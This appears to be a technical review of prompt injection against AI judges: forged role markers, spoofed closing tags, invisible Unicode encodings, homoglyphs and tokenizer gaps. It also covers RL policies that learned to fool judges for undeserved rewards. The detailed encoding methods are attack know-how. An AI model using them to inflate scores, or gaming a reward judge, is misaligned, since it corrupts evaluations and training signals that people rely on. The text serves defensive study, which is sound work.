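# Spoofed delimiters, fake system tags and invisible characters in text scored by AI judges

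## How a judge prompt is built and where submitted text can interfere

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or labels text written by people or other models. Researchers use AI judges to compare chatbots, schools use them to mark answers, and AI developers use them to produce scores for training new models. A program places the text in a longer prompt that also contains the grading instructions, and the judge responds to the prompt as a whole. The author of the text therefore writes part of the judge's prompt. An author who wants a better score than the text deserves can make that part look like another part of the prompt, or add content that human readers will not see. Both are forms of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it should only process as an instruction.

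*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the judging procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the context (usually a prompt template), ⊕ is the operation that combines them, P is the language model, and E is the evaluation. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same formula, R = P(X, C), with a comma in place of the ⊕. The comma suggests two separate inputs, so the formula with ⊕ is more accurate for running systems, where the model usually receives the item and the context as a single stretch of text.

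Most judges do one of three jobs. Gros and Gleave (2026) use a standard example of each in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, a study from the safety research group FAR.AI. In the first, the judge is given a grade-school maths problem, a reference answer and a candidate response, and marks the response correct or incorrect. In the second, it rates a single response to an open question from 1 to 10. In the third, it compares two responses, A and B, and rates which is better and by how much on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle.

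### From template to verdict

A judge template is fixed text with slots for the question, the response under evaluation (the response field) and sometimes a reference answer. If the response arrives as a PDF or a web page, a program first extracts the plain text. The program then fills the slots, often by plain string substitution. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a grading service that the company is now retiring, marks a slot with double curly braces. Its sample template puts the reference answer and the model's answer in one message, separated only by a short label with a colon.

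Some templates don't even label the submitted text. WebArena, a benchmark that tests AI agents on web tasks, uses a judge for part of the scoring. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), it pastes the agent's final answer straight into the judge's prompt, with no delimiter (characters that mark where a field begins or ends) between answer and rubric. Other systems use delimiters, and some also escape the response, rewriting its special characters so that they no longer count as structure. Escaping borrowed from web pages covers only web syntax. In Handlebars, a common template language, it rewrites angle brackets and quotation marks but leaves square brackets and colons alone, according to *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026). It therefore alters a forged tag but not a forged label ending in a colon.

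The filled template becomes one or more messages, each with a role: system for the operator's instructions, user for the request, and assistant for the model's own replies. Developers handle these messages as a list, but the model needs one continuous sequence. A set of rules called the chat template converts the list into that sequence, with role markers to show who is supposed to be speaking. The markers differ from model to model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, shows two chat models that use quite different markers despite being built on the same base model. The chat template usually ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant reply. Without that marker, according to the guide, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

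The next step is tokenizing, which cuts the text into pieces (tokens) and converts each into a number that the language model can take as input. Role markers often have a reserved token, a single vocabulary entry kept for template structure. Whether the same characters typed by hand also become that token can depend on the tokenizer's settings. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokenizer turned the typed characters of the assistant marker into the reserved token, one number. With an option that treats such strings as ordinary text, the same characters became six numbers. In the default case, the model receives the same input as it would from the real template, so it cannot detect the forgery from the marker itself.

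The judge then generates its output one token at a time, conditioning each token on everything before it. It may write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. Every token in the response field can shift the probability of the verdict, and the architecture does not restrict that influence to the merits of the answer.

Finally, a verdict parser, which is ordinary code, extracts the score or choice from the judge's output. The reference parser for the rating task in Gros and Gleave's study takes the first number in square brackets that it finds. If a response gets the judge to repeat a top score in brackets in its reasoning, the parser records that score, even if the judge then concludes that the answer deserves a 1. The parser also missed many ratings from Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which often wrote them in a slightly different form. It could read only 32% to 72% of the model's outputs, depending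 on the prompt layout. OpenAI's service avoids searching free text by asking for a separate numeric field, and it counts any non-numeric output as 0.

### What the author controls

The threat model assumes that an attacker controls only the response field. The operator controls the template, the question, the reference answer, the choice of model and the parser.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) describe this for automatic grading in education in *Important You should give me full credits!*. The attacker is a student who adds a string to an otherwise unchanged answer. The student submits once, sees at most the final score, and does not know the model, the prompt or the rubric. Because exam questions are secret until the exam, the student needs one string that works on all of them. Formally, the student looks for the string x that maximizes the sum of f(q, a′, r) − f(q, a, r) over questions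 and answers, where f is the grader's score, q the question, r the rubric, a the honest answer and a′ the same answer with x added.

People who submit text differ more in what they know about the template than in what they control. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that classifies prompt injections by how attackers build them, assumes an attacker who knows what kind of system they are targeting but not the exact wording of its prompt. To forge a closing tag, such an attacker has to guess its spelling, unless the judge prompt is public, as benchmark prompts often are. It also helps to know where the text will appear. In a pairwise comparison, an attacker may not know whether their response will be shown as A or B. If the operator assigns positions at random, a fixed string in favor of one letter can succeed at most half the time.

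Some attacks on judges fall outside this threat model. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* also describes a way to make a fake language model answer both the agent's and the judge's calls in WebArena. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to forge anything in the response field, so careful use of delimiters won't prevent the attack.

Studies report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the manipulated text gets the result its author wanted. The definition of success depends on the task. Li and colleagues count any score above that of the honest answer. Gros and Gleave count a "correct" verdict on a response that solves nothing, a rating of at least 5 out of 10, or an outright win over a strong reference response. Equal success rates are therefore not equivalent findings if the definitions differ.

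### A worked example

Suppose a school's judge template asks for a score from 1 to 10 and encloses the pupil's answer in a pair of tags. A pupil who thinks that water boils at 50 degrees submits that answer, followed by a closing tag spelled as in the template, a note written to look like it came from the grading system, and a new opening tag. Once the submission is inserted into the template, the prompt looks like this, with descriptions in square brackets replacing the forged parts.

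```
1  Score the answer inside the response tags from 1 to 10.
2  Question: At what temperature does water boil at sea level?
3  <response>
4  Water boils at 50 degrees Celsius.
5  [closing tag, identical to line 8]
6  [note in the style of the grading system: answer checked, top score due]
7  [opening tag, identical to line 3]
8  </response>
9  Write the score as a single number.
```

The program that built the prompt stored the response in a separate variable before inserting it as lines 4 to 7, so at that point it had an exact record of who wrote what. A grader with access to this record would see a wrong answer followed by some suspicious text. But the program sends only the finished string, without the record of who wrote each line.

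Software that read the tags strictly would divide the same nine lines differently. The first closing tag, on line 5, ends the response, so the response is only line 4. Line 6 is outside the tags, at the same level as lines 1, 2 and 9, which the school wrote. Lines 7 and 8 enclose a second, empty response. The pupil reopened the tag for neatness, because otherwise the template's own closing tag on line 8 would have no matching opening tag.

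The judge computes the probability of the next token from all nine lines at once, without a tag parser or access to the program's record. In the text on which models train, a closing tag usually ends something, and an official-sounding line outside the tags usually comes from whoever set the task. These patterns make the pupil's note more likely to work. Other features make it less likely to work, such as the empty second response and the oddity of announcing a score in a request for one. The note shifts the odds of a high score, but how much forged boundaries affect real judges depends heavily on the model and the task.

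The attack could also work without a forged boundary. A judge could correctly parse line 6 as part of the response and still act on it, much as the judge in WebArena can act on an answer in which the agent merely claims to satisfy the rubric. The tags make the note more plausible.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The pupil's trick works like SQL injection. A website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database takes it as the end of the input and executes whatever follows as a command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with placeholders and sends the values separately. The database then never interprets the values as commands, whatever characters they contain.

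Willison's post relays a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who likened turning typed marker strings into reserved tokens to SQL injection. The comparison fits the tokenizer because it is a parser with exact rules, which a programmer can change. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) describes a template layer that writes the reserved token numbers itself, so that no typed text can produce them. Existing settings offer less protection because they skip some of the markers that templates use, as *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) documents.

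The comparison with SQL injection stops holding after the tokenizer. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and values separately, but a language model only predicts the next token, so training it to respect a boundary makes crossings rarer without ruling them out. In the worked example, the school could escape the pupil's closing tag so that a tag parser would divide the prompt correctly, but the judge would still receive a line that resembles an official note. *Nameless Tokenization* acknowledges that its own method likewise does not address injections written in plain language.

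Gros and Gleave attribute the gap partly to missing tools. A recent version of Python can keep a template separate from its inserted values until the final text is assembled, so a program could in principle send the boundaries to a model provider along with the text. But providers have no standard way to receive them. Developers instead use quotation marks, tags and warnings to distrust the contents, all of which are themselves text in the prompt.

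David C recommends that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what the system can do afterwards, for instance by denying it access to sensitive tools. This is sound advice for an assistant that reads email, but it helps much less with a judge, because the attacker only wants to influence the score, and a judge must be able to give a score to be useful.

### Five families of formatting attack

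The attacks fall into five families, which differ in the processing step they exploit.

| Family | What the author puts in the submitted text | Processing step it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Forged role markers | Imitations of the marks that open a system, user or assistant message | Tokenizing, if typed characters become reserved tokens; otherwise generation, because the model knows the look of the markers |
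| Closing delimiters | A copy of the quote, tag or heading that ends the response field, then text posing as part of the template | Slot filling without effective escaping |
| Invisible characters | Unicode characters that display as nothing, such as zero-width spaces | Tokenizing, which gives them numbers like any other character |
| Hidden document text | Ordinary words that styling conceals, such as white letters on white | Text extraction, which drops the styling and keeps the words |
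| Markdown and look-alike characters | Headings, bold type and other layout; letters from other alphabets that resemble Latin ones | Generation, where layout can pass for quality or structure; also any filter that searches for exact spellings |

The third and fourth families are easily confused because both deceive a human reader. White text on a white page consists of normal letters, so anyone who looks at the prompt can read it once a program has extracted it. A zero-width character stays invisible even in the extracted text, and only an inspection of the character codes reveals it. Damianakis and Psounis separate the two on similar grounds. They treat concealment by styling as a delivery method, since it doesn't change the model's input, and they treat invisible characters that reach the model as part of the attack text itself. A grant application can contain either kind. *Making AI-Assisted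 Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats the whole application as adversary-controlled and includes formatting, whitespace and Unicode among the possible hiding places.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and found that the median template combined three techniques. The pupil's response in the example also combines a closing delimiter, an imitation of the grading system and a claim that someone has already checked the answer, and that claim would be an attack even without any formatting.

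### When the score trains a model

A judge that wrongly passes an exam answer gives one pupil an unearned mark, but the same error has larger consequences when the score is a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces many responses, each receives a reward, and an update makes the well-rewarded kind more frequent. The policy fills the response field thousands of times, so anything that happens to fool the judge gets reinforced, even if no one intends it. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* documentation describes a commercial service that works this way. Graders, which can be language models, supply the reward, and the policy's output is substituted into a template at run time.

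*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which small Qwen models were trained on grade-school maths, with another small Qwen model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. Without any restraint on the training, the judge's scores rose while real accuracy peaked early, and the policy produced "excessive brackets and new HTML tags". A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. After training, it solved 72.9% if a fixed rule had checked its answers, but only 1.9% if the judge had scored them. With the judge still scoring, a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model raised accuracy to 55.5%, and the paper's own method raised it to 67.8%. The judge was weak by current standards, so the size of the collapse is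 little guide to what would happen with a stronger one, but accuracy collapsed even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt.

The weakness a policy finds depends on both the policy and the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the policy produces it times the rate at which the judge accepts it. With their 256 responses per training step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge a quarter of the time would earn about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.25). In their 36 main runs, no pattern below 1.92 undeserved rewards per step took hold. They tracked fourteen patterns, including fake system notices, verdicts wrapped in HTML or Markdown, and verdicts in look-alike Unicode letters. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, the first pattern to take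 hold was the one with the highest exposure, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

Difficulty also mattered, and every case of exploitation occurred on the hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response gets a weight of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). On hard problems, where a trick is often the only response in the group to earn a reward, q was around 0.2 at the start and the weight was close to 2. On easy problems, q was above 0.6 and the weight was 0.7 to 0.8.

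Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the policy's earlier training data because the untouched policy almost never produced any of them (19 times in 174,760 responses). Control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Planting is not always necessary, though, since the brackets and tags in the gradient regularization study appeared without it. Forged system messages also have no special advantage. In two runs that set an imitation system notice against a bare assertion that the answer was correct, the assertion won out both times because the judge accepted it about three times as often. A newer judge, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, accepted only two of the planted strings, on 1.5% and 0.4% of problems.

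Judges also enter training through preference labels. A judge picks the better of two responses, thousands of these choices train a separate reward model, and the reward model then scores the policy. The gradient regularization study used this setup in another experiment, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. If responses with a forged heading win comparisons they should lose, the reward model can learn to favour such headings. Fixing the judge does not correct the reward model, so someone has to find the bad labels and retrain the reward model. OpenAI suggests a check that works for either route, which is to compare the automatic scores with those of human experts and suspect the grader if only the automatic scores rise.

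## What inspecting templates, tokenizers and Unicode shows

Ordinary software handles most of the steps that turn a submitted answer into the judge's input. Anyone who can run that software can check what happens to a forged marker or an invisible character without calling a model. The checks take very little compute, and their results are exact because an escaping function with fixed settings always rewrites the same characters and a tokenizer always produces the same numbers for the same text.

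### Which markers survive HTML escaping

In a Handlebars template, double curly braces escape the inserted text, and triple curly braces insert it unchanged. The documentation presents double braces as the safe default, which is good advice for web pages, where a stray angle bracket can start a tag or a script. But developers also use Handlebars to build prompts, for instance in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit, and escaping may miss role markers that don't contain angle brackets.

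For *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Mohammadreza Rashidi wrote a text in each of six marker formats that forges a new turn in the conversation, then passed it through Handlebars escaping. The survival rate is the share of a text's distinct markers that came out byte for byte the same. The escaping function rewrites angle brackets, quotation marks, ampersands and equals signs, but leaves hashes, square brackets and colons unchanged.

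| Marker format | How the markers look | Markers that survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatML | Words inside angle brackets and vertical bars | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 | The same style with different words | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |
| XML | Role names in tags | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2 | A mixture of square and angle brackets | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Markdown | Role names in headings that start with hashes | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
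| Human/Assistant labels | Role names followed by a colon | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

Escaping does not change Markdown headings or Human/Assistant labels, so a developer who follows the documentation gets no protection in these formats and no warning. HTML escaping would not protect the colon label in OpenAI's sample grader template either.

Escaping also alters honest answers, although a capable judge can probably still read them. If a pupil writes `3 < 5`, the judge receives `3 &lt; 5`, and an answer that contains program code changes much more.

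### A check on four models

Judging by the survival rates, escaping should make attacks in the angle-bracket formats succeed less often and make no difference to headings and labels. Rashidi tested this with 5,760 trials on four models. The 16 scenarios covered eight kinds of application, such as customer support, translation and content moderation. In each, the prompt contained a secret and an instruction never to reveal it. The attacker controlled one field, such as a document or a support ticket, and tried to make the model either abandon its task and print a meaningless code word or reveal the secret. Each attack ran in the six marker formats and as a plain instruction without markers, each both raw and escaped, three times per model, for a total of 5,376 attacks. The other 384 trials contained no attack, and no model printed the code word or the secret in any of them.

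GPT-3.5 Turbo printed the code word in 97% of raw trials and 91% of escaped ones, and GPT-4.1 mini in 96% and 94%. Both models obeyed the plain instruction at least 94% of the time even without forged markers, so removing the markers could hardly help. GPT-3.5 Turbo had some room to improve only in the Llama-2 format, where escaping cut the success rate from 88% to 52%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of 0% in every format, escaped or not.

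GPT-4o mini is the most informative of the four because it was vulnerable without being at the ceiling. Its overall rate for the code word fell from 68% to 54% with escaping, and the drop came from the formats in which escaping destroys markers:

| Format | Survival rate | Success, raw | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
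| Llama-2 | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
| Human/Assistant labels | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Plain instruction | no markers | 88% | 90% |

Models revealed the secret less often, so escaping could have a visible effect on this attack even with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Escaping lowered that model's rate from 50% to 35% for Llama-3 markers and from 35% to 27% for XML, while headings stayed at 33% and labels at 12%. Each percentage comes from only 16 scenarios. The three repetitions add little independent evidence because they used identical prompts at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Rashidi doesn't claim significance for any single format, and the agreement in direction across formats is better evidence than the difference for any one of them.

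The table also shows that, on GPT-4o mini, the plain instruction succeeded far more often than raw forgeries in ChatML, Llama-2 or Llama-3 style, which the survival rates don't predict. The prompt template changed along with the forgery, so this result doesn't establish that forged markers backfire. The ChatML attack had to break out of a prompt that used ChatML markers for the real instructions, while the plain attack faced a prompt without markers. GPT-4o mini may have followed the real instructions more closely when markers surrounded them.

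Rashidi concludes that escaping leaves three of seven formats fully exposed. That count seems to include the plain instruction, which has no markers to escape. Of the other six formats, two are fully exposed and Llama-2 is partly exposed. All four models are now old and none was grading anything, so the success rates are a poor guide to current judges. The survival rates will hold as long as Handlebars escapes the same characters.

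### One string, two encodings

In all these trials, the models received the forged markers as ordinary text. This may not hold when an operator runs an open model on their own servers, as Willison's Phi-3 example showed.

A typical tokenizer first searches the text for strings on a list of added tokens and replaces each match with the single number assigned to that token. It then cuts the remaining text into roughly word-sized pieces, breaks those into bytes, and merges the bytes into common fragments called subwords. A forged marker that matches a string on the list skips these later stages, unless the operator turns off the first stage for that marker, in which case the later stages split it into punctuation and word fragments.

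Zhan, Song and colleagues study this choice in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the marker that opens a turn can likewise be encoded as one reserved token or six subwords. Each token number selects a vector that the model learned in training, and the model computes only with these vectors, so the two encodings are different inputs. Both decode to exactly the same text, so an operator who reads the logs has to record the token numbers to tell which one the model received.

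The serving software makes this choice, often without the operator noticing. Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a popular program for running open models. The markers reached the model as reserved tokens from both user messages and tool results. If a judge ran on the same software with default settings, whoever wrote a response could include real role markers. In the same study's experiments, how much this helped an attacker varied widely between models.

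### What the usual option misses

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option, split_special_tokens, that encodes reserved markers as ordinary subwords. The option affects only added tokens labeled "special", and only the model's configuration files show which ones are. Developers usually give this label to the markers for system, user and assistant turns. They often leave it off tool-protocol tokens, which mark where a tool call or its result begins and ends, so the option doesn't split those.

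To find out how common the gap is, Zhan and colleagues tested the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could load without custom code. For each model, they encoded the string of every added token with and without the option. If the string became the same single token both times, the option had missed it. They then checked that an attacker could insert the token by writing its string inside a message, and excluded tokens that the template would have produced anyway. Many of the models share a tokenizer configuration, and combining those that behave identically left 67 groups.

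In 33 of the 67 configurations, the option missed at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could place. These configurations cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. Each had between 1 and 19 missed tokens, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10 and Qwen3 had 6, while Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models had none. These counts include the markers that open and close a model's written reasoning, so not every missed token relates to tools. The option missed role markers in only four models.

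The gap matters most when a judge receives the submitted text as a tool result, an arrangement that Gros and Gleave evaluate as a form of quarantine. On an affected model, the text's author could write the marker that ends the tool result, and the option would let it through as a reserved token. A judge that receives the text in an ordinary user message depends more on the role markers, which the option nearly always covers.

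The option gives no error when it misses a token. Zhan and colleagues describe another repair that fails silently. A programmer might skip the matching stage by calling the tokenizer's subword component directly. This stops forged markers, which are the strings a programmer would naturally test, but it also skips the stages that prepare other text. As a result, honest answers lose leading spaces and some accents, and an emoji produces no tokens.

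Their own encoder removes only the matching stage, and only for the untrusted text. It has to encode that text separately from the template. If a program encoded the markers as subwords, decoded everything into one string and tokenized it again, the reserved tokens would return. Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, needs a further step because its five tool-protocol tokens are part of the main vocabulary, so ordinary merging can produce them. For such models, the encoder finds the shortest token sequence that spells the text without the forbidden tokens. Such a sequence always exists because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

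All of this assumes that the operator controls the tokenizer. Customers of a hosted model send text and usually can't see the resulting tokens. Some hosted services reject text that contains reserved markers, but a customer can only learn this from the documentation or by testing it.

### Characters that display as nothing

Unicode gives every character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The capital letter R, for example, is U+0052. Some code points have no shape of their own because they control how other characters appear. These include the zero-width space (U+200B), which marks a place where a line may break, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), the zero-width joiner (U+200D), and the zero-width no-break space (U+FEFF).

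Two invisible characters are enough to write any message in binary. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), which tests whether models follow invisible instructions, uses the zero-width space for 0 and the non-joiner for 1. Each character of the message takes eight binary digits. The letter R, for example, is encoded as 01010010, so it becomes five zero-width spaces and three non-joiners. Graves's example instruction has two words and 12 characters, counting the space, so it needs 96 invisible characters. The test places them between the first and second words of a visible question. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) outlines a similar scheme that uses the joiner and the no-break space as separators.

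Tag characters need only one invisible character per letter, so the 12-character instruction takes 12. Adding the hexadecimal number E0000 to the code point of a printable ASCII character (a basic Latin letter, digit or punctuation mark) gives its invisible counterpart, so R becomes U+E0052. Subtracting the same number recovers the message. In UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode as bytes, a zero-width character takes three bytes and a tag character four, so the zero-width version adds 288 bytes and the tag version 48. Anyone who compared the byte count with the visible length would notice either one.

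Most Unicode tag characters are no longer deprecated, although security papers often describe the whole block that way. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, deprecates the use of tag characters to mark the language of a text, which was their original purpose. According to Wikipedia's *Tags (Unicode block)*, U+E0020 to U+E007E stopped being deprecated in Unicode 8.0 and U+E007F in Unicode 9.0, and emoji now use them to spell out regional flags such as Scotland's. A filter that removes only deprecated characters would therefore let almost any tag message through, but removing the whole block would break those flags.

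Variation selectors are a third way to hide data. A selector normally picks a version of the character before it, for example to turn a plain check mark into a colored emoji. It displays nothing after an ordinary letter. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 256 selectors, 16 from U+FE00 to U+FE0F and 240 from U+E0100 to U+E01EF. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte value, and the 12-character instruction would take 12 selectors.

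Gao and colleagues also ran the selectors through the tokenizers of six models. Llama 3.1's tokenizer encoded 91% of them as three tokens each, and the other five encoded at least 92% as four tokens each. None of these tokenizers drops the characters, and a short invisible string can add many tokens. Decoding such a string may reveal no message. Gao and colleagues searched for selector sequences that shift a model's output, which don't need to spell anything.

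Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of all 235 code points in Unicode's Control and Format categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, and some may still show up in certain browsers or editors. The two categories include the zero-width and tag characters, but Unicode classes variation selectors as combining marks, so a filter built on the Format category would miss them.

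Homoglyphs are visible, but readers mistake them for other characters. Cyrillic а (U+0430), for example, looks the same as Latin a (U+0061) in most fonts. If an author swaps it into a word that a filter searches for, the filter finds no match. The same swap stops a forged marker from becoming a reserved token, because the tokenizer also looks for an exact spelling. The model may still recognize the forgery's resemblance to a marker.

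### What normalization changes and what it leaves

Developers often start cleaning up Unicode text with normalization, which rewrites different encodings of the same text in one standard form. For example, é can be a single code point or an e followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. The mildest two, NFC and NFD, only unify encodings that should always look and behave the same. NFKC also replaces many stylistic variants with plain characters. It splits every character into its simplest parts, puts combining marks in a fixed order, and then rejoins letters and accents where a combined character exists.

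NFKC turns full-width, circled and superscript characters into ordinary ones and splits ligatures into letters. A filter that looks for a suspicious phrase will then find it even if the author wrote it in full-width letters. But NFKC never changes pure ASCII text, so it doesn't remove or alter a forged closing tag, a Markdown heading or a label with a colon. It also doesn't change Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. Zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors also remain in the text.

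NFKC can help an attacker. A program that looks for ordinary angle brackets ignores the full-width less-than sign (U+FF1C), but NFKC converts it into an ordinary one. If normalization runs after escaping, a forged tag that the escaping function ignored becomes a real one. Joining two normalized strings also doesn't always produce a normalized string. If a response begins with a combining accent, normalizing the finished prompt can merge the accent with the last template character before the slot.

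The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For example, NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so a judge given the normalized text would see a pupil's correct 2⁵ = 32 as 25 = 32.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a separate method for finding look-alikes across alphabets, which computes a "skeleton" for each of two strings and compares them. A program first splits accented characters into parts. It then removes all characters with the property "default ignorable", which covers zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors. It replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike from a published list, then splits accented characters again. For text that mixes writing directions, the program puts the characters in display order before these steps. If the skeletons are equal, the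 strings are confusable. The word "paypal" with Cyrillic а has the same skeleton as the all-Latin version.

| Character | NFKC | Confusable matching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters, tag characters, variation selectors | Unchanged | Removed before the comparison |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | Unchanged | Treated as Latin a |
| Full-width a (U+FF41) | Becomes Latin a | Treated as Latin a |
| ASCII digit 1 | Unchanged | Treated as the letter l |

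A judge should never read the skeleton itself, because an answer of 11 would become two letters, as the last row shows. The standard says that skeletons are not for display and compares them to hash codes, which programs use only to check for matches. An operator could compute the skeleton of each tag in a response, compare it with that of the template's closing tag, and flag any match without changing the response.

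The list has about 6,565 mappings, according to the blogger paultendo's post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The list and NFKC disagree on these characters because the list goes by appearance. For instance, the old long s (ſ) looks like an f, so the list maps it to f, while NFKC maps it to s. A program that runs NFKC first will therefore miss some visual matches.

Confusable matching also produces false alarms. The Unicode Consortium designed it for short identifiers such as usernames and domain names, and warns that its tests for look-alikes in other alphabets will flag many legitimate Latin or Cyrillic strings. Checking for words that mix alphabets would be simpler, but it would miss a word written entirely in look-alikes from one other alphabet, such as "scope" spelled in Cyrillic letters.

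Deleting every invisible character would also damage legitimate text. In Persian, only a zero-width non-joiner distinguishes the expression for "a letter", which contains it, from the one for "names of". Malayalam needs the same character to spell "eyewitness" correctly, and Sinhala needs a joiner to write "Sri Lanka" properly. Graves adds that many emoji depend on joiners. The Unicode Consortium therefore suggests allowing joiners and non-joiners in identifiers only where they can affect the appearance of the surrounding letters. English words have no such places, so a judge's operator could use the rule to catch Graves's 96 characters without damaging a Persian essay. The rule makes no exception for zero-width spaces, so it would catch those among the 96 wherever they appeared.

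### What happens after the characters arrive

In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless describe a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in an assignment using invisible tag characters. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot then gets an answer with a telltale line at the end. They first tested whether a hidden 256-byte message survives ordinary handling. Word, Google Docs, PDF text export, email and the main learning platforms kept it unchanged in at least 95% of trials, but posts on X lost it. A student could use the same channels to send invisible text to a judge.

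They then asked models to do the assignments, with twelve trials per model, and examined separately whether the tag characters reach a model and whether it obeys them. According to Aiersilan and colleagues, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B both received the characters, but Qwen3-235B added the telltale line every time and Qwen2.5-72B never did. Tokenizer output alone would not have predicted this difference, just as the survival rates did not predict that Haiku 4.5 would resist forged labels that GPT-4o mini always obeyed.

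Inferring a model's input from its behavior is no safer. Llama 3 never added the line either, and Aiersilan and colleagues conclude that its tokenizer lost the characters. That is doubtful, at least for Llama 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that its tokenizer encoded most of the variation selectors they tested as three tokens each, including some from the same region of Unicode as the tag characters. Encoding a single tag character would settle the question. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, told the user that the message contained hidden instructions and summarized them, but did not carry them out.

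## Experiments on whether models believe forged boundaries

Tokenizer output shows what a model receives, but finding out how the model responds requires running it. Most controlled experiments on forged boundaries use agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In a typical experiment, a user asks an agent for something harmless, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction, and the researchers check whether the agent follows that instruction. None of the experiments in this section tests a judge.

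Success rates for attacks on agents are a poor guide to how often forged text changes a judge's score, because an attack on an agent has to make it call the wrong tool, while an attack on a judge may only need to turn a 6 into a 7. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because a judge also has to infer which parts of a single sequence of tokens came from the operator. A model that mistakes a forged user message in a tool result for a real one could make the same mistake with a forged message in the response it is scoring.

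### From ChatBug to ChatInject

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, pointed out that a chat template sets a rigid format that the model must follow but the user need not. A user can end a message with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by the first words of a harmful answer. The model may then continue that answer instead of deciding whether to give one.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) extended forged boundaries to tool results. It wrapped an instruction in the target model's own markers, so that the tool result seemed to end and a system or user message to begin. The paper used two benchmarks that later studies also use, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent gives a model one poisoned tool response and checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete tasks and checks whether the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

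Replacing a plain-text injection with the forged template raised the average success rate across six open models from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. A forged conversation, in which a fake assistant had already agreed to the request, reached 52.33% on InjecAgent.

Templates from other models also worked on AgentDojo, and they worked better the more they resembled the target model's template. Markers from OpenAI's open gpt-oss model raised the attack's success rate against the closed GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. When Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of a template's characters, the attack still did better than plain text.

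These results suggest that an attacker doesn't need the reserved token, but they aren't conclusive. Changing a marker's characters changes both its appearance and its token IDs, so the experiment can't show which the model responds to.

### The same characters with and without the reserved token

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan and colleagues kept the characters fixed and changed only the token IDs. Their forged block closes the tool result, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user turn. The forged markers are reserved tokens in one version of each prompt and ordinary subwords in another.

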